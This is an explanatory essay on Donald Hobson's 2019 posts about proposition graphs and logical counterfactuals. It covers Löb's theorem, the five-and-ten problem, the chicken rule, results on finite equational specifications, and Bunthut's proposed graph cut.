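# Donald Hobson's Proposition Graphs and the Problem of Logical Counterfactuals

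## Why an agent that reasons by proof needs logical counterfactuals

*Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs* (2019) is a series of three posts by Donald Hobson on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites for discussion of rationality and AI safety. The first appeared on 22 August. Hobson looks for a way to formalise logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a logically false or unprovable statement were true. He rebuilds first-order logic (the logic of "not", "and" and "for all" that underlies most of mathematics) so that proving a theorem amounts to finding a path through an infinite maze. He constructs the maze, but the series ends before he defines a counterfactual.

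### Why implication will not do

Everyday counterfactuals concern things that could have happened differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that the Americas would be very different if colonial powers had not invaded. We can imagine that history, but it is much less clear what to imagine when the premise is "7 is even", or "this program returns 10" for a deterministic program that in fact returns 5.

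The obvious way to formalize "if A were true, B would be true" is as the classical implication A → B. This is false only when A is true and B is false, so a false A implies everything. "If 7 is even, then 8 is odd" is true, and so is "if 7 is even, then 8 is even". Such implications are also easy to prove. If a theory refutes A, it can prove A → B for any B. Assuming A gives "A or B", and since the theory also proves that A is false, B follows. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

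For a decision-maker this is fatal, because choosing means comparing the result of one action with the results of the others. Only one action will actually happen. As Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, puts it, it is then a true fact about a deterministic universe that any other choice would have made Santa appear. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which evaluates a choice by asking what follows if the agent's algorithm has a given output.)

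### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and a scheme for proof by induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. PA is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, the always-false proposition. It is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers, which is a stronger property.

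Formulas, proofs and computer programs are finite strings, and finite strings can be encoded as numbers. PA can therefore express statements about programs, such as "A returns 5", and about its own proofs. The notation □P abbreviates the arithmetical statement "P has a proof in PA".

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. The formula □P → P means only that P is true if PA proves it, yet PA can't prove the formula except for those P that it proves anyway. Readers of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* worked through the example of 2 + 2 = 5 on LessWrong. Because PA refutes 2 + 2 = 5, the formula for this P is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 5 has no proof", and so to the consistency of PA. If PA proved its own consistency, it would by Löb's theorem prove 2 + 2 = 5.

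The proof of the theorem uses a self-referring sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → P. If L has a proof, then PA proves □L → P. PA also proves □L, because it can check the proof of L, so PA proves P. PA can formalise this argument, which gives □L → □P. Combining this with the hypothesis □P → P gives □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, and therefore □L and P.

### The five-and-ten problem

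Now let an agent choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and let it care only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set this up with a proof-based agent, meaning one that searches for proofs of "if I take this action, I get this utility" and takes the action with the best proven result. The agent A and its environment U are two short programs:

```
A():  search, up to some limit, for a proof of
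        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        where x and y come from {0, 5, 10} and x > y
      if the search succeeds, return 5
      otherwise return 10

U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

Each program has access to the source code of both, through a standard trick called quining. If the search runs long enough, the agent takes 5. This is surprising because the environment pays out whatever the agent picks, so one would expect the search to fail and the agent to default to 10.

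Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The second half looks plainly wrong. The derivation runs as follows.

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent's search finds it, with x = 5 and y = 0, and the agent returns 5.
2. Then U() = 5, so the first half of P is true. The statement A() = 10 is false, so it implies anything, including U() = 0, and the second half is true as well. Hence P is true.
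3. Steps 1 and 2 use nothing but the two source codes, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

The argument contains no false statements. PA also proves the sensible statement that if A() = 10 then U() = 10, directly from the code of U. The two statements about taking 10 are compatible because together they imply that the agent does not take 10, which is true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action has a bad result, which holds only because the agent does not take the action. Thinking longer does not help the agent, because its own choice keeps the proof correct.

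Step 1 assumes that if P has a proof, the agent finds it, but a search with a limit might miss it. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length fixes this, and MIRI's *Research* page lists a paper that proves one for proofs of at most n characters. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) avoids the problem by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement has a proof. His agent has no default action, so it goes wrong only if it knows enough about the order of its own search, for instance that a proof of "10 yields 0" would come before any proof of "10 yields 10". Without some such asymmetry, the same reasoning would show that the agent takes 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

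Demski and Garrabrant concede that their program "slightly cheated" in this respect, because it returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 by default. An agent that looks for any proofs about its actions, shortest first, gets the simple case right, but only by luck, because the honest proofs are very short. An earlier LessWrong post, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first raising the problem, adds a long computation to the branch of the environment that yields 10. The honest proof has to work through that computation, so the spurious proof, which can ignore it, may be much shorter.

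### The chicken rule

The best-known remedy, which predates that post by a few months, is an extra first step in Slepnev's 2011 agent. If the formal system proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action at once. Otherwise, it looks for the utility of each action and picks the best. Slepnev called the extra step "playing chicken with the universe", and Benson-Tilsen credits it to Vladimir Nesov.

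Suppose the five-and-ten agent includes this step and uses an oracle to do the searching, and suppose again that PA proves P. PA proves from the code of U that taking 10 yields 10, and from P that taking 10 yields 0, so it proves that the agent does not take 10. The chicken rule then makes the agent take 10 and receive 10, so P is false. The earlier argument for □P → P therefore fails, and Löb's theorem can no longer be used to derive P. If PA is sound, it cannot prove P in any other way either, because any proof of P would make P false. Slepnev's own proof has the same form but concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in one box only if the agent will leave untouched a second box containing a thousand dollars.

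Benson-Tilsen showed that a certain class of agents is guaranteed the best available outcome only if they check the highest utility first, which is another form of the chicken rule. These agents go through the possible utilities of each action in a fixed order and store the first one that PA can prove. If PA proves that the agent will not take an action, it can also prove every utility for that action, so the agent stores the first utility on the list. If that utility is low, it may be the reason the agent avoids the action. If it is the highest, the agent would take an action that PA had proved it would not take, so PA, if sound, never proves this about any action.

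Even so, he did not find the rule "wholly satisfactory". The agent sabotages its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that can edit its source code would keep the clause. The rule also does not extend well to agents that use probabilities.

The more basic problem here is that the rule keeps PA from settling what the agent will do but doesn't explain what would follow if a refuted statement were true. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example in which a program always returns "Low", in an environment that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. A proof-based procedure then has to determine which option would have been best for that program. PA proves that the program returns neither High nor Medium, so it also proves that if the program returns either one, it earns 3. The procedure may well recommend Medium as a result. The program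 being evaluated is a constant, so it cannot play chicken. Slepnev acknowledged the lack of an account of counterfactuals in 2011, when he wrote that nobody could say exactly what separates a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one.

### MIRI's interest in the problem, and Hobson's link to it

Soares, Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant wrote these papers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI systems smarter than humans. *Embedded Agency* surveys the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, and lists logical counterfactuals among the major open problems. A video game player can treat the game as a function from button presses to results. An embedded agent has no such function, because its choice is itself a fact about the environment that it may be able to deduce. Löb's theorem often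 comes up for the same reason. In an introduction reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explains that the theorem shows the basic self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

Demski and Garrabrant regarded the case as a sign of confusion about what it means to evaluate an action, not as a mistake they expected future machines to make with money. The problem arises even when everything about the world is known and the task is only to pick the larger sum. It also remains when the agent is uncertain. An agent that computes expected utility by conditioning on its actions has to divide zero by zero for any action it is certain not to take. Forcing it to take every action occasionally at random avoids this, but what happens when an agent steals at random may differ from what happens when it is the sort of agent that steals, particularly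 if a prospective employer can read its source code.

Hobson's series came out of MIRI's Summer Fellows Program in August 2019, which CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) describes as an extended retreat for mathematicians and programmers working on AI alignment. On 22 August the attendees spent the day writing posts for the Alignment Forum. Pace's *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (2019) lists Hobson's Part 1 among these posts, along with Demski's "Troll Bridge", a related puzzle about proof-based agents. Hobson therefore took part in the writing day, but this is no evidence that he worked for MIRI. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) lists "Troll Bridge" under posts by staff and interns and does not mention Hobson. A reader of Pace's *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #1* (2019) asked why anyone might want Hobson's graph, and a reply, evidently from Hobson, said that its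 use for logical counterfactuals was still unfinished.

MIRI has since largely left this kind of research. It began to scale back its alignment work in late 2020, according to MIRI (2024), and turned to policy and public communication. In June 2024 it announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave to work independently, because MIRI's leadership doubted that such research could produce significant results in time.

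### Causal surgery, and the graph that logic lacks

Judea Pearl gives a good account of counterfactuals for ordinary cause and effect. His method, which Soares and Fallenstein summarise, uses a graph with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if the agent took action a, one cuts the arrows into the action node, sets the node to a, and traces the effects along the arrows leading out. The causes of the real action then no longer matter, so no contradiction arises. A proof-based agent would benefit from a similar method, one that makes "A() = 10" true while disconnecting it from the reasons it is false.

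Intervening on an agent's move in a causal graph gives the wrong counterfactual when another agent runs the same algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither program causes the other's move, so intervening on one leaves the other's probability of cooperating fixed at some p. Cooperation then appears to earn 2p and defection 2p + 1, so defection appears better for every p. But because the programs are identical, one cannot defect while the other cooperates. The intervention should be on the output of the algorithm they both run, so that both moves change together.

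That calls for a graph of logical dependence as well as causal dependence, and Soares and Fallenstein report that nobody knew how to draw one or how a change should spread through it. Exact copies of an algorithm are hard enough to recognise when one is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. It is harder still to deal with an opponent that mirrors the agent 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, or one that reasons with only a rough model of the agent. A commenter on Slepnev's post points out that anyone who could find every instance of the agent in the world, in order to operate on it, would already have solved the problem. Hobson's series starts from a different kind of graph, whose nodes are logical expressions and whose edges are single proof steps.

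## Hobson's graph, in which a proof is a path

The proposition graph of a formal theory has one node for each well-formed expression. An edge joins two nodes if a single use of an equivalence rule turns one expression into the other. An equivalence rule is a two-way substitution that applies to any part of an expression, however deeply nested. One of Hobson's rules is α ∧ α ≡ α, where ∧ means "and" and α stands for any expression. With ∨ for "or", this rule turns ((a → b) ∧ (a → b)) ∨ c into (a → b) ∨ c, or the reverse.

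A component is a set of nodes joined to one another by paths. Proving a statement means finding a path to it from ⊤, the always-true proposition. In the summary of *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs*, Hobson describes this as thinking about whether expressions are similar or different, rather than whether they are true or false, as in ordinary logic.

### Propositional logic as a maze

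The first post covers propositional logic, whose expressions consist of ⊤, ⊥, letters such as p and q, and connectives. Hobson's rules reorder and rebracket the parts of an expression, duplicate a part or merge two copies, and create or delete parts that don't affect its truth. He pictures an expression as a tree with its main connective at the top, where a part that occurs twice can appear once with two lines running to it. He also pictures the expressions as places in an infinite maze, with the rules as the passages between them.

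Ordinary proofs don't look like paths, because their main rule, modus ponens, derives q from two premises, p and p → q. This can't be drawn as two edges into q, since two edges into a node ought to mean two separate ways of reaching it. Bunthut, a LessWrong user who tried to build counterfactuals on Hobson's graph, gave this as a reason for wanting single-premise rules. Darmani replied that the difficulty was superficial, since one could use a hypergraph, whose edges can join more than two nodes, or combine the premises into one. Bunthut answered that single premises also make it easier to cut a graph in two, because no inference can then take one premise from each side of the cut.

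Hobson combines the premises with "and". The standard laws of Boolean algebra show how this reproduces modus ponens, if p → q abbreviates ¬p ∨ q:

```
p ∧ (¬p ∨ q)
(p ∧ ¬p) ∨ (p ∧ q)        distribute "and" over "or"
⊥ ∨ (p ∧ q)               replace the contradiction by ⊥
p ∧ q                     delete ⊥
p ∧ (q ∧ q)               copy q
(p ∧ q) ∧ q               rebracket
(p ∧ (¬p ∨ q)) ∧ q        run the first three steps backwards
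```

The last line still contains both premises, with the conclusion added. Now suppose p and p → q are axioms, so the theory has the rules p ≡ ⊤ and (p → q) ≡ ⊤. The path starts at ⊤, copies it to get ⊤ ∧ ⊤, and turns the copies into the two axioms. It then follows the steps above to add q, turns the axioms back into ⊤, and deletes the ⊤s, which leaves q. In a longer proof, each new line joins the conjunction in the same way. When the desired conclusion appears, the path makes an extra copy of it and retraces everything else back to ⊤.

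Hobson claims that every tautology (a statement true whatever the truth values of its letters) is reachable from ⊤, and every contradiction from ⊥. This is correct for any set of rules that yields the Boolean laws. We can use those laws to rewrite any expression as a list of the cases in which it is true, so two expressions with the same truth table are connected to the same list. If p is the only letter, there are four components, containing ⊤, ⊥, p and ¬p respectively. With n letters there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

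He also claims that two statements share a component exactly when they are provably equivalent. For one direction, take a path from φ to ψ. Applying it to only the right-hand side of the tautology φ ↔ φ leads to φ ↔ ψ, so the theory proves the equivalence. For the other direction, suppose there is a path from ⊤ to φ ↔ ψ. Then φ is connected to φ ∧ ⊤, hence to φ ∧ (φ ↔ ψ), and by Boolean laws to φ ∧ ψ. The same argument connects ψ to φ ∧ ψ, and so to φ.

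Logicians studied these components long before Hobson. Adolf Lindenbaum introduced the method in the 1920s and Alfred Tarski developed it. The Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra of a theory has one element for each class of provably equivalent sentences, and "and", "or" and "not" act as operations on these classes. For Peano arithmetic (PA), one element contains every sentence PA proves and another contains every sentence it refutes. If PA is consistent, the sentence stating that it is consistent is in neither.

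The algebra is too coarse for counterfactuals. In the five-and-ten problem, PA refutes "A() = 10", so this statement belongs to the same element as "7 is even" and ⊥. Any method that distinguishes between the consequences of these statements has to use the paths within a component of Hobson's graph, and the algebra doesn't record those paths.

### Numbers, substitution and "for all"

The second post extends the graph to first-order theories by giving each expression a type. Truth values have type B and numbers have type N. The successor function S takes a number to the next one, and "<" takes two numbers to a truth value, so 3 < 7 can stand wherever a letter like p can. Hobson suggests four rules for "less than":

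- Sα < Sβ ≡ α < β
- α < 0 ≡ ⊥
- 0 < Sα ≡ ⊤
- ¬(α < β) ≡ β < Sα

The number 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. The proof that 1 is less than 2 has two edges. The first rule leads from S0 < SS0 to 0 < S0, and the third leads from there to ⊤. The false statement that 2 is less than 1 is also two edges from ⊥, since SS0 < S0 becomes S0 < 0 and then ⊥. In general, deciding whether m is less than n with these rules takes min(m, n) + 1 steps. Searching for a proof backwards from ⊤ is harder, because ⊤ has infinitely many neighbours. The third rule alone connects it to 0 < Sα for every α.

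A rule such as Sα < Sβ ≡ α < β already holds for all numbers, but a first-order theory must also be able to express "for all" within its statements. Hobson treats variables as symbols like 0 and adds a symbol, Sub, for substitution. Sub(X, 5, 3 + X) means the result of replacing X with 5 in 3 + X. One rule moves Sub inside a sum, another moves it inside S, a third replaces X with 5 when Sub reaches it, and a fourth removes Sub when it reaches 0. Six edges lead from Sub(X, 5, 3 + X) to 3 + 5. Rules for addition, which the post omits, would continue the path to 8.

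"For all" is a symbol with two inputs, a variable and a statement. Hobson gives four axioms, each of which he intends to be equivalent to ⊤: everything equals itself, equal things are interchangeable, what holds for all X holds for any particular value, and "for all" distributes over implication. He adds the rule ∀(X, ⊤) ≡ ⊤. Because rules apply to any part of an expression, the steps of a proof can be applied inside the quantifier. If a path leads from ⊤ to p without depending on a particular X, the same steps lead from ∀(X, ⊤) to ∀(X, p).

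Hobson says only that he believes these rules, "or something like" them, produce predicate logic. As printed they do not, because the axiom for equality is unsound. In ordinary notation, the axiom is that for all X and Y, if α = β, then φ has the same truth value as φ with Y in place of X. Nothing connects α and β to X and Y. Let α and β both be 0, and let φ be X < 1. The axiom then makes X < 1 equivalent to Y < 1 for all X and Y. If X is 0 and Y is 1, then 0 < 1 is equivalent to 1 < 1, but the rules for "less than" lead from the first to ⊤ and from the second to ⊥. The theory would therefore equate ⊤ with ⊥, and every statement would be provable. The usual axiom has X = Y where Hobson has α = β, so this is probably a slip. The fourth axiom also lacks its "≡ ⊤".

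Other gaps need more than a corrected letter. The post has no rule for what Sub does to a variable other than the one it replaces. Sub should leave Y unchanged when replacing X, but a rule that left every variable unchanged would also apply to X and make X equivalent to 5. The theory therefore needs a way to check that two variables differ. Sub must also avoid capturing variables under a quantifier. "For every X there is a Y with X < Y" is true of the numbers, but carelessly substituting Y for X gives the false statement "there is a Y with Y < Y". Standard systems also allow one to infer from a statement without X, such as Y < 3, that it holds for all X. Hobson's axioms do not imply this, so another axiom or rule is needed. Logicians know how to supply all of these, and Hobson's hedge allows for such additions.

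### Reproducing any formal system

Hobson's main theorem would make such details less important. It applies to any computably enumerable equivalence between expressions, which means that a computer program can list all the equivalent pairs, even if it never finishes. Provable equivalence in PA is an example, because a program can list all proofs. The relation must also respect substitution, so that if a and b are equivalent, f(a) and f(b) are too. According to the theorem, finitely many extra symbols and equivalence rules are enough to make all these equivalences hold. Hobson concludes that any formal system whose proofs a computer can check has an equivalence graph.

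The outline of the proof builds a computer out of rewriting rules. It introduces a new type for strings of bits, with a constant called end and one-place symbols 0 and 1, so that 0(1(end)) stores the string 01. Other rules join strings end to end. Simply joining two strings would lose track of where the first one stops, so Hobson adds a symbol P with two inputs and three rules. Two of the rules, one for each kind of bit, take the first bit off the second input, put it at the front of the first input, and write a 0 outside P. The third rule applies when the second input has no bits left, and replaces P with a 1 followed by the first input. For the string 01, the steps are:

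```
P(end, 0(1(end)))
0(P(0(end), 1(end)))
0(0(P(1(0(end)), end)))
0(0(1(1(0(end)))))
```

The result is 00110. The two leading zeros give the length of the string, the 1 ends the count, and the last two digits are the original string reversed. The pair J(α, β) is P(end, α) followed by P(end, β), and a reader can tell where each part stops because each begins with its string's length.

Hobson stores a whole expression as bits by pairing a code for its main symbol with the codes of its parts. A symbol Conv turns the bits back into an expression of the original type. The proof that two expressions are equivalent then proceeds as follows.

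1. From Conv(α), where α is the code of the first expression, one rule leads to a Turing machine about to read J(α, β). Here β can be any string at all, so the path can simply guess the code of the second expression.
2. The machine, an idealised computer with a read–write head on a tape, checks whether the program for the equivalence ever lists this pair. Each step is an edge. For example, TM1(n(α)) ≡ 1(TM3(α)) means that a machine in state 1 that reads a blank, n, writes a 1, moves along and enters state 3.
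3. If the machine finds the pair, another rule adds a symbol called success, which moves to the outside of the expression.
4. The path then runs the computation backwards to restore the original tape, with the success symbol still attached.
5. A final rule turns a restored tape with this symbol into Conv(β), the second expression.

Hobson acknowledges that his proofs are not fully formalised. The theorem is also too weak, because it requires the wanted equivalences to hold but does not exclude others. The single rule α ≡ β, for all α and β of the same type, would satisfy it, even though it would put ⊤ and ⊥ in one component. The theorem should also state that no other equivalences hold between the original expressions.

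The outline does not yet establish that stronger version, because Hobson allows any Turing machine. Suppose the machine wipes its tape after rejecting a pair. Two different starting tapes then lead to the same blank tape. Every edge works in both directions, so a path can run forwards from the first tape to the blank one and then backwards to the second. This path joins the first expressions of the two pairs, whether or not they are equivalent. A reversible machine, in which no two situations lead to the same next situation, would avoid this. Every Turing machine has a reversible counterpart that keeps a record of the computation, so Hobson's construction appears repairable.

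Given a correct finite set of rules, a systematic search will eventually find a path between two nodes if there is one, but it may go on forever if there is none. For PA and other sufficiently strong theories, no algorithm can decide in every case whether two nodes share a component.

### Earlier results on finite sets of equations

Hobson's graph is a way of drawing equational logic, in which one proves an equation by repeatedly replacing equals with equals. Computer scientists looking for precise descriptions of data types, such as lists or numbers with their operations, studied how much a finite set of equations can define. One of their results is the version of Hobson's theorem with "and no others", which Bergstra and Tucker announced in *Algebraic specifications of computable and semicomputable data structures* (1979), forty years before his posts.

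Bergstra and Tucker (1986), in *Algebraic specifications of computable and semicomputable datatypes*, give a fuller account. They call a data type semicomputable if a program can list all pairs of expressions that have the same value. They prove that a data type is semicomputable exactly when finitely many equations define it, provided the equations may use additional operations and types. Equations define a data type if they prove two expressions equal exactly when those expressions have the same value. Bergstra and Tucker write out the proof for data types with a single type and state that it extends to several.

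Their proof uses arithmetic where Hobson's uses a Turing machine. They add the natural numbers as a new type and give every expression a code number. A new function, here called val, maps each code to the value of its expression. Because the data type is semicomputable, two simple arithmetical functions g and h can list the codes of all pairs of equal expressions, as (g(0), h(0)), (g(1), h(1)), and so on. The equation val(g(x)) = val(h(x)) then yields every equality they want. A finite number of other equations describe the arithmetic and make val agree with the original operations. All these equations are true when the symbols have their intended meanings, so they cannot prove a false equality. Hobson's outline has no comparable argument.

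The extra symbols are necessary. Bergstra and Tucker consider the natural numbers with only zero, successor and squaring. Any true equation in these symbols that contains a variable is trivial, with the same expression on both sides. The other true equations are about particular numbers, such as the square of 2 being 4, and finitely many of them cannot determine the square of every number. With addition and multiplication included, five equations are enough: two for each new operation and one that defines the square of x as x times x.

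Whether the extra type is also necessary was still an open problem in 1986. Later work considered expansions, which Khoussainov defines in *On finitely presented expansions of semigroups, algebras, and groups* as adding functions but keeping the same elements and constants. *On Finitely Presented Expansions of Computably Enumerable Semigroups* (2012) constructs a semicomputable semigroup that no expansion can define with finitely many equations (a semigroup is a set with one associative operation). Khoussainov reports examples among groups too. New functions on the existing elements are therefore not always enough, so Hobson had good reason to put his bit strings in a separate type.

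These theorems determine which expressions are connected, but not how long the paths between them are. Hobson's Turing machine can give the same equivalences between the original expressions as Bergstra and Tucker's arithmetical functions, but through completely different paths.

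## What Part 3 adds, and the definition that is missing

The length of a path in Hobson's graph depends on which equivalence rules he happened to write down. If a logician adds p ∨ ¬p ≡ ⊤ to a set of rules that already implies it, the graph gains edges and some proofs become shorter, although the same statements remain provable. A counterfactual based on the distance between two nodes (the number of edges on the shortest path) could then change with the notation. Hobson's third post addresses this by defining when two theories are "trivial distortions of each other".

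### Theories and translations

Part 3 begins with a stricter definition of a theory, as a list [ψ, ρ, Ξ, type, arity]. ψ is the set of symbols, Ξ is the set of types, and "type" and "arity" give the types of each symbol's output and inputs. ρ is the set of equivalence rules. Each rule is a pair of templates, which are expressions in which letters such as α stand for arbitrary parts. Hobson now writes e ≡ f if a single edge joins e and f, and e ∼ f if a path does. His first two posts used ≡ for both.

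A translation from a theory S to a theory T (Hobson's word is "transjection") assigns a template of T to each symbol of S, in a way that respects the types. This fixes the translation of every expression, because one can work from the inside out:

Q(s(v₁, …, vₙ)) = Q(s)(Q(v₁), …, Q(vₙ))

Nothing so far stops a translation from sending every expression to 0. The translations that count are those that neither merge nor split components:

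e ∼ f in S if and only if Q(e) ∼ Q(f) in T

If there is such a translation from S to T, Hobson writes S ≲ T. If there is also one from T to S, he writes S ≈ T and regards the theories as equivalent.

The condition covers infinitely many pairs of expressions, so Hobson proves a theorem that makes it easier to check. Suppose Q translates S to T and R translates T to S, and that translating an expression there and back always returns it to its original component, so that R(Q(e)) ∼ e, and likewise starting from T. Suppose also that each translation turns the two sides of every rule into connected expressions. Then S ≈ T. The second assumption ensures that Q turns every edge, and therefore every path, into a path. Conversely, if Q(e) ∼ Q(f), then R turns the path between them into a path from R(Q(e)) to R(Q(f)). The first assumption connects the ends of this path to e and f, so e ∼ f. For theories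 with finitely many symbols and rules, a finite list of paths is enough to verify both assumptions.

### Two theories of the integers

Hobson's example uses two small theories with a single constant, 0. The first, T1, has two functions, a and b, which stand for adding 1 and subtracting 1. Without the brackets, its rules are:

- abα ≡ α
- baα ≡ α

Two expressions are in the same component exactly when the number of a's minus the number of b's is the same for both, so there is one component for each integer.

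The second theory, T2, has three functions and less obvious rules:

- fffggα ≡ α
- fα ≡ hgα
- fhα ≡ hfα
- ghα ≡ hgα

Here f, g and h stand for adding 2, −3 and 5. The rules preserve an expression's total, since fffgg adds 6 − 6 = 0, and f and hg both add 2. Hobson states without proof that expressions with the same total are also connected. To prove this, one can replace every f with hg and then put the g's and h's in any order. The first rule then removes three h's together with five g's, and two expressions with equal totals differ only by a multiple of that combination. T2 therefore also has one component for each integer.

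To translate T1 into T2, Hobson replaces a with ffg, which adds 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and b with fg, which adds 2 − 3 = −1. In the other direction, f becomes aa, g becomes bbb and h becomes aaaaa. Translating a into T2 and back gives aaaabbb, which reduces to a after three cancellations. The other symbols work similarly, so T1 ≈ T2.

The translations preserve components but not distances. Cancelling ab takes one edge in T1. In T2 the same expression is ffgfg, and Hobson's path has four edges:

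```
ffgfg
ffghgg       replace the third f by hg
ffhggg       swap g and h
fffgg        replace hg by f
(nothing)    delete fffgg
```

No shorter path leads from ffgfg0 to 0, because the only edge into 0 comes from fffgg0, which has no neighbour in common with ffgfg0. Cancelling ba, for which Hobson gives no path, takes five edges: fgffg → fgfhgg → fghfgg → fhgfgg → fffgg → the empty string. So multiplying by a fixed number does not convert distances in T1 into distances in T2.

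The distortion in this example is limited, since each edge in T1 becomes at most five edges in T2, and a path of n edges therefore becomes one of at most 5n. A similar limit holds for any translation between theories with finitely many rules if no template uses the same input twice. If a template copies its input, as when ¬α becomes "neither α nor α", each change inside α has to be made twice, and k nested copies can require 2ᵏ times as many steps.

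Hobson's definition also makes more theories equivalent than his description suggests. Adding a second constant, 0′, to T1 with no new rules gives a theory with two separate copies of the integers, and a and b never lead from one to the other. T1 translates into this theory unchanged. The translation back replaces a with aa, b with bb and 0′ with a0, which sends one copy to the even numbers and the other to the odd numbers. Both translations keep distinct components distinct, so the theories are equivalent by Hobson's definition, although T1 has only one copy of the integers. The conditions in his theorem would exclude this case, because no pair of translations can take both copies into T1 and return each to its original place. Logicians make a similar distinction between mutually interpretable and bi-interpretable theories. Hobson would do better to adopt the theorem's conditions as his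 definition.

### Averaging over equivalent theories

Part 3 ends with a plan for using the relation. No single theory has the right distances, so Hobson hopes to look at all equivalent theories, "weighted by simplicity", and get something like proof length that is less arbitrary and allows for partly true statements. He doesn't say how to measure simplicity or what quantity to average.

These omissions matter more than they may seem to, for a reason his posts don't give. Let φ be any theorem of T, however hard to prove, and add the rule φ ≡ ⊤. The new rule connects only expressions that were already connected, so the components stay the same. Leaving every symbol unchanged is then a valid translation in both directions, and it satisfies the stricter conditions too. The new theory is therefore equivalent to T, so every theorem of T is one edge from ⊤ in some member of the class. Similarly,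 adding ψ ≡ ⊥ for any refutable statement ψ puts it one edge from ⊥.

The distance from ab0 to 0 also has no upper limit across equivalent theories. Replacing the rule abα ≡ α in T1 with a chain from abα through c₁α, c₂α and so on up to cₙα, and then to α, means that cancelling ab takes n + 1 edges. The new theory is still equivalent to T1 because the added symbols do nothing, so a translation back to T1 can delete them. Any average distance over the equivalent theories therefore depends entirely on the weights.

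A natural choice is to weight each theory in proportion to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of its shortest description. The average distance from ab0 to 0 is then infinite, because some very short descriptions specify enormous values of n. One could instead average 2⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance from ⊤, so that distant theorems count for little. But adding the shortcut φ ≡ ⊤ to a theory takes only about as many extra bits as writing φ. The theory with the shortcut contributes a fixed amount to the average however long the original proof was, so the score of φ can't fall below a floor set by the length of the statement. A short theorem with an extremely long proof would therefore score much higher than its proof length suggests. Another weighting might work better, but Hobson would have to propose one and explain why it gives sensible counterfactuals.

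### Joining a false statement to ⊤

The page for *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs* lists no fourth part. The series therefore ends with a plan and a test for equivalent theories, without defining when a logical counterfactual is true.

The obvious definition would be to add a rule A ≡ ⊤ for the false premise A and see which statements then have a path from ⊤. If the theory refutes A, this fails completely. A path already leads from A to ⊥, so the new rule merges the components of ⊤ and ⊥. Every other statement α then joins them:

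```
α
α ∧ ⊤        add ⊤
α ∧ A        use the new rule
α ∧ ⊥        follow the refutation of A inside the "and"
⊥
```

This is the principle of explosion expressed as a path. If A was d edges from ⊥, every statement is now at most d + 3 edges from ⊥. To avoid this, one would have to remove some edges as well as add one, as Pearl does when he cuts the arrows into a node before setting its value.

### Bunthut's cut

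Bunthut, the LessWrong user who wanted single-premise rules, attempted this on Hobson's graph. Bunthut was trying to prevent what they call "outthinking the counterfactual", in which a reasoner assumes a false premise but, after enough thought, proves it false and reaches a contradiction. Bunthut describes the result as "not workable as is".

Removing the node for a single statement is not enough, because all the same proofs can go through its double negation. Suppose a path leads from ⊤ through p to q. One can start with ¬¬⊤ instead, follow the same steps inside the two negations to ¬¬p and ¬¬q, and then delete the negations. This path reaches q without visiting p. Bunthut therefore cuts through a whole set of statements:

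1. Choose a theorem e, whose truth under the counterfactual is in question.
2. Choose a set C that does not contain e, such that every proof of e passes through C and no member of C is superfluous.
3. Let B be the set of all statements that have a proof avoiding C.
4. Find every step that leads from B to a member of C or to the negation of one. Ban that substitution everywhere in the graph, including inside larger expressions.
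5. For each member of C, add a rule that makes either the statement or its negation equivalent to ⊤.

Suppose the new graph has no path from ⊤ to ⊥. If it has a path from ⊤ to e, then e would be true under the conditions chosen in step 5. If it has a path from ⊤ to ¬e, then e would be false.

A toy theory, which is not Bunthut's, shows how this works. Its symbols are ⊤, ⊥, ¬, p and q, and its rules are ¬¬α ≡ α, ¬⊤ ≡ ⊥, p ≡ ⊤ and q ≡ p. Here q is true because p is. To ask what would happen to q if p were false, we let C contain p, ¬¬p, ¬¬¬¬p and so on. Every step from B into C uses the rule p ≡ ⊤, so step 4 bans that rule. Negating every member of C then adds rules such as ¬p ≡ ⊤. A path leads from ⊤ to ¬p and then, by q ≡ p, to ¬q. No path leads from ⊤ to ⊥, since all the remaining rules hold if p and q are both false. The definition gives the right answer, that q would be false.

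The example also shows why the ban has to apply inside larger expressions. If Bunthut removed only the edge between ⊤ and p, we could still use p ≡ ⊤ to turn ¬p into ¬⊤ and then into ⊥. Since ¬p is now equivalent to ⊤, this would make ⊤ equivalent to ⊥, and everything would collapse as before.

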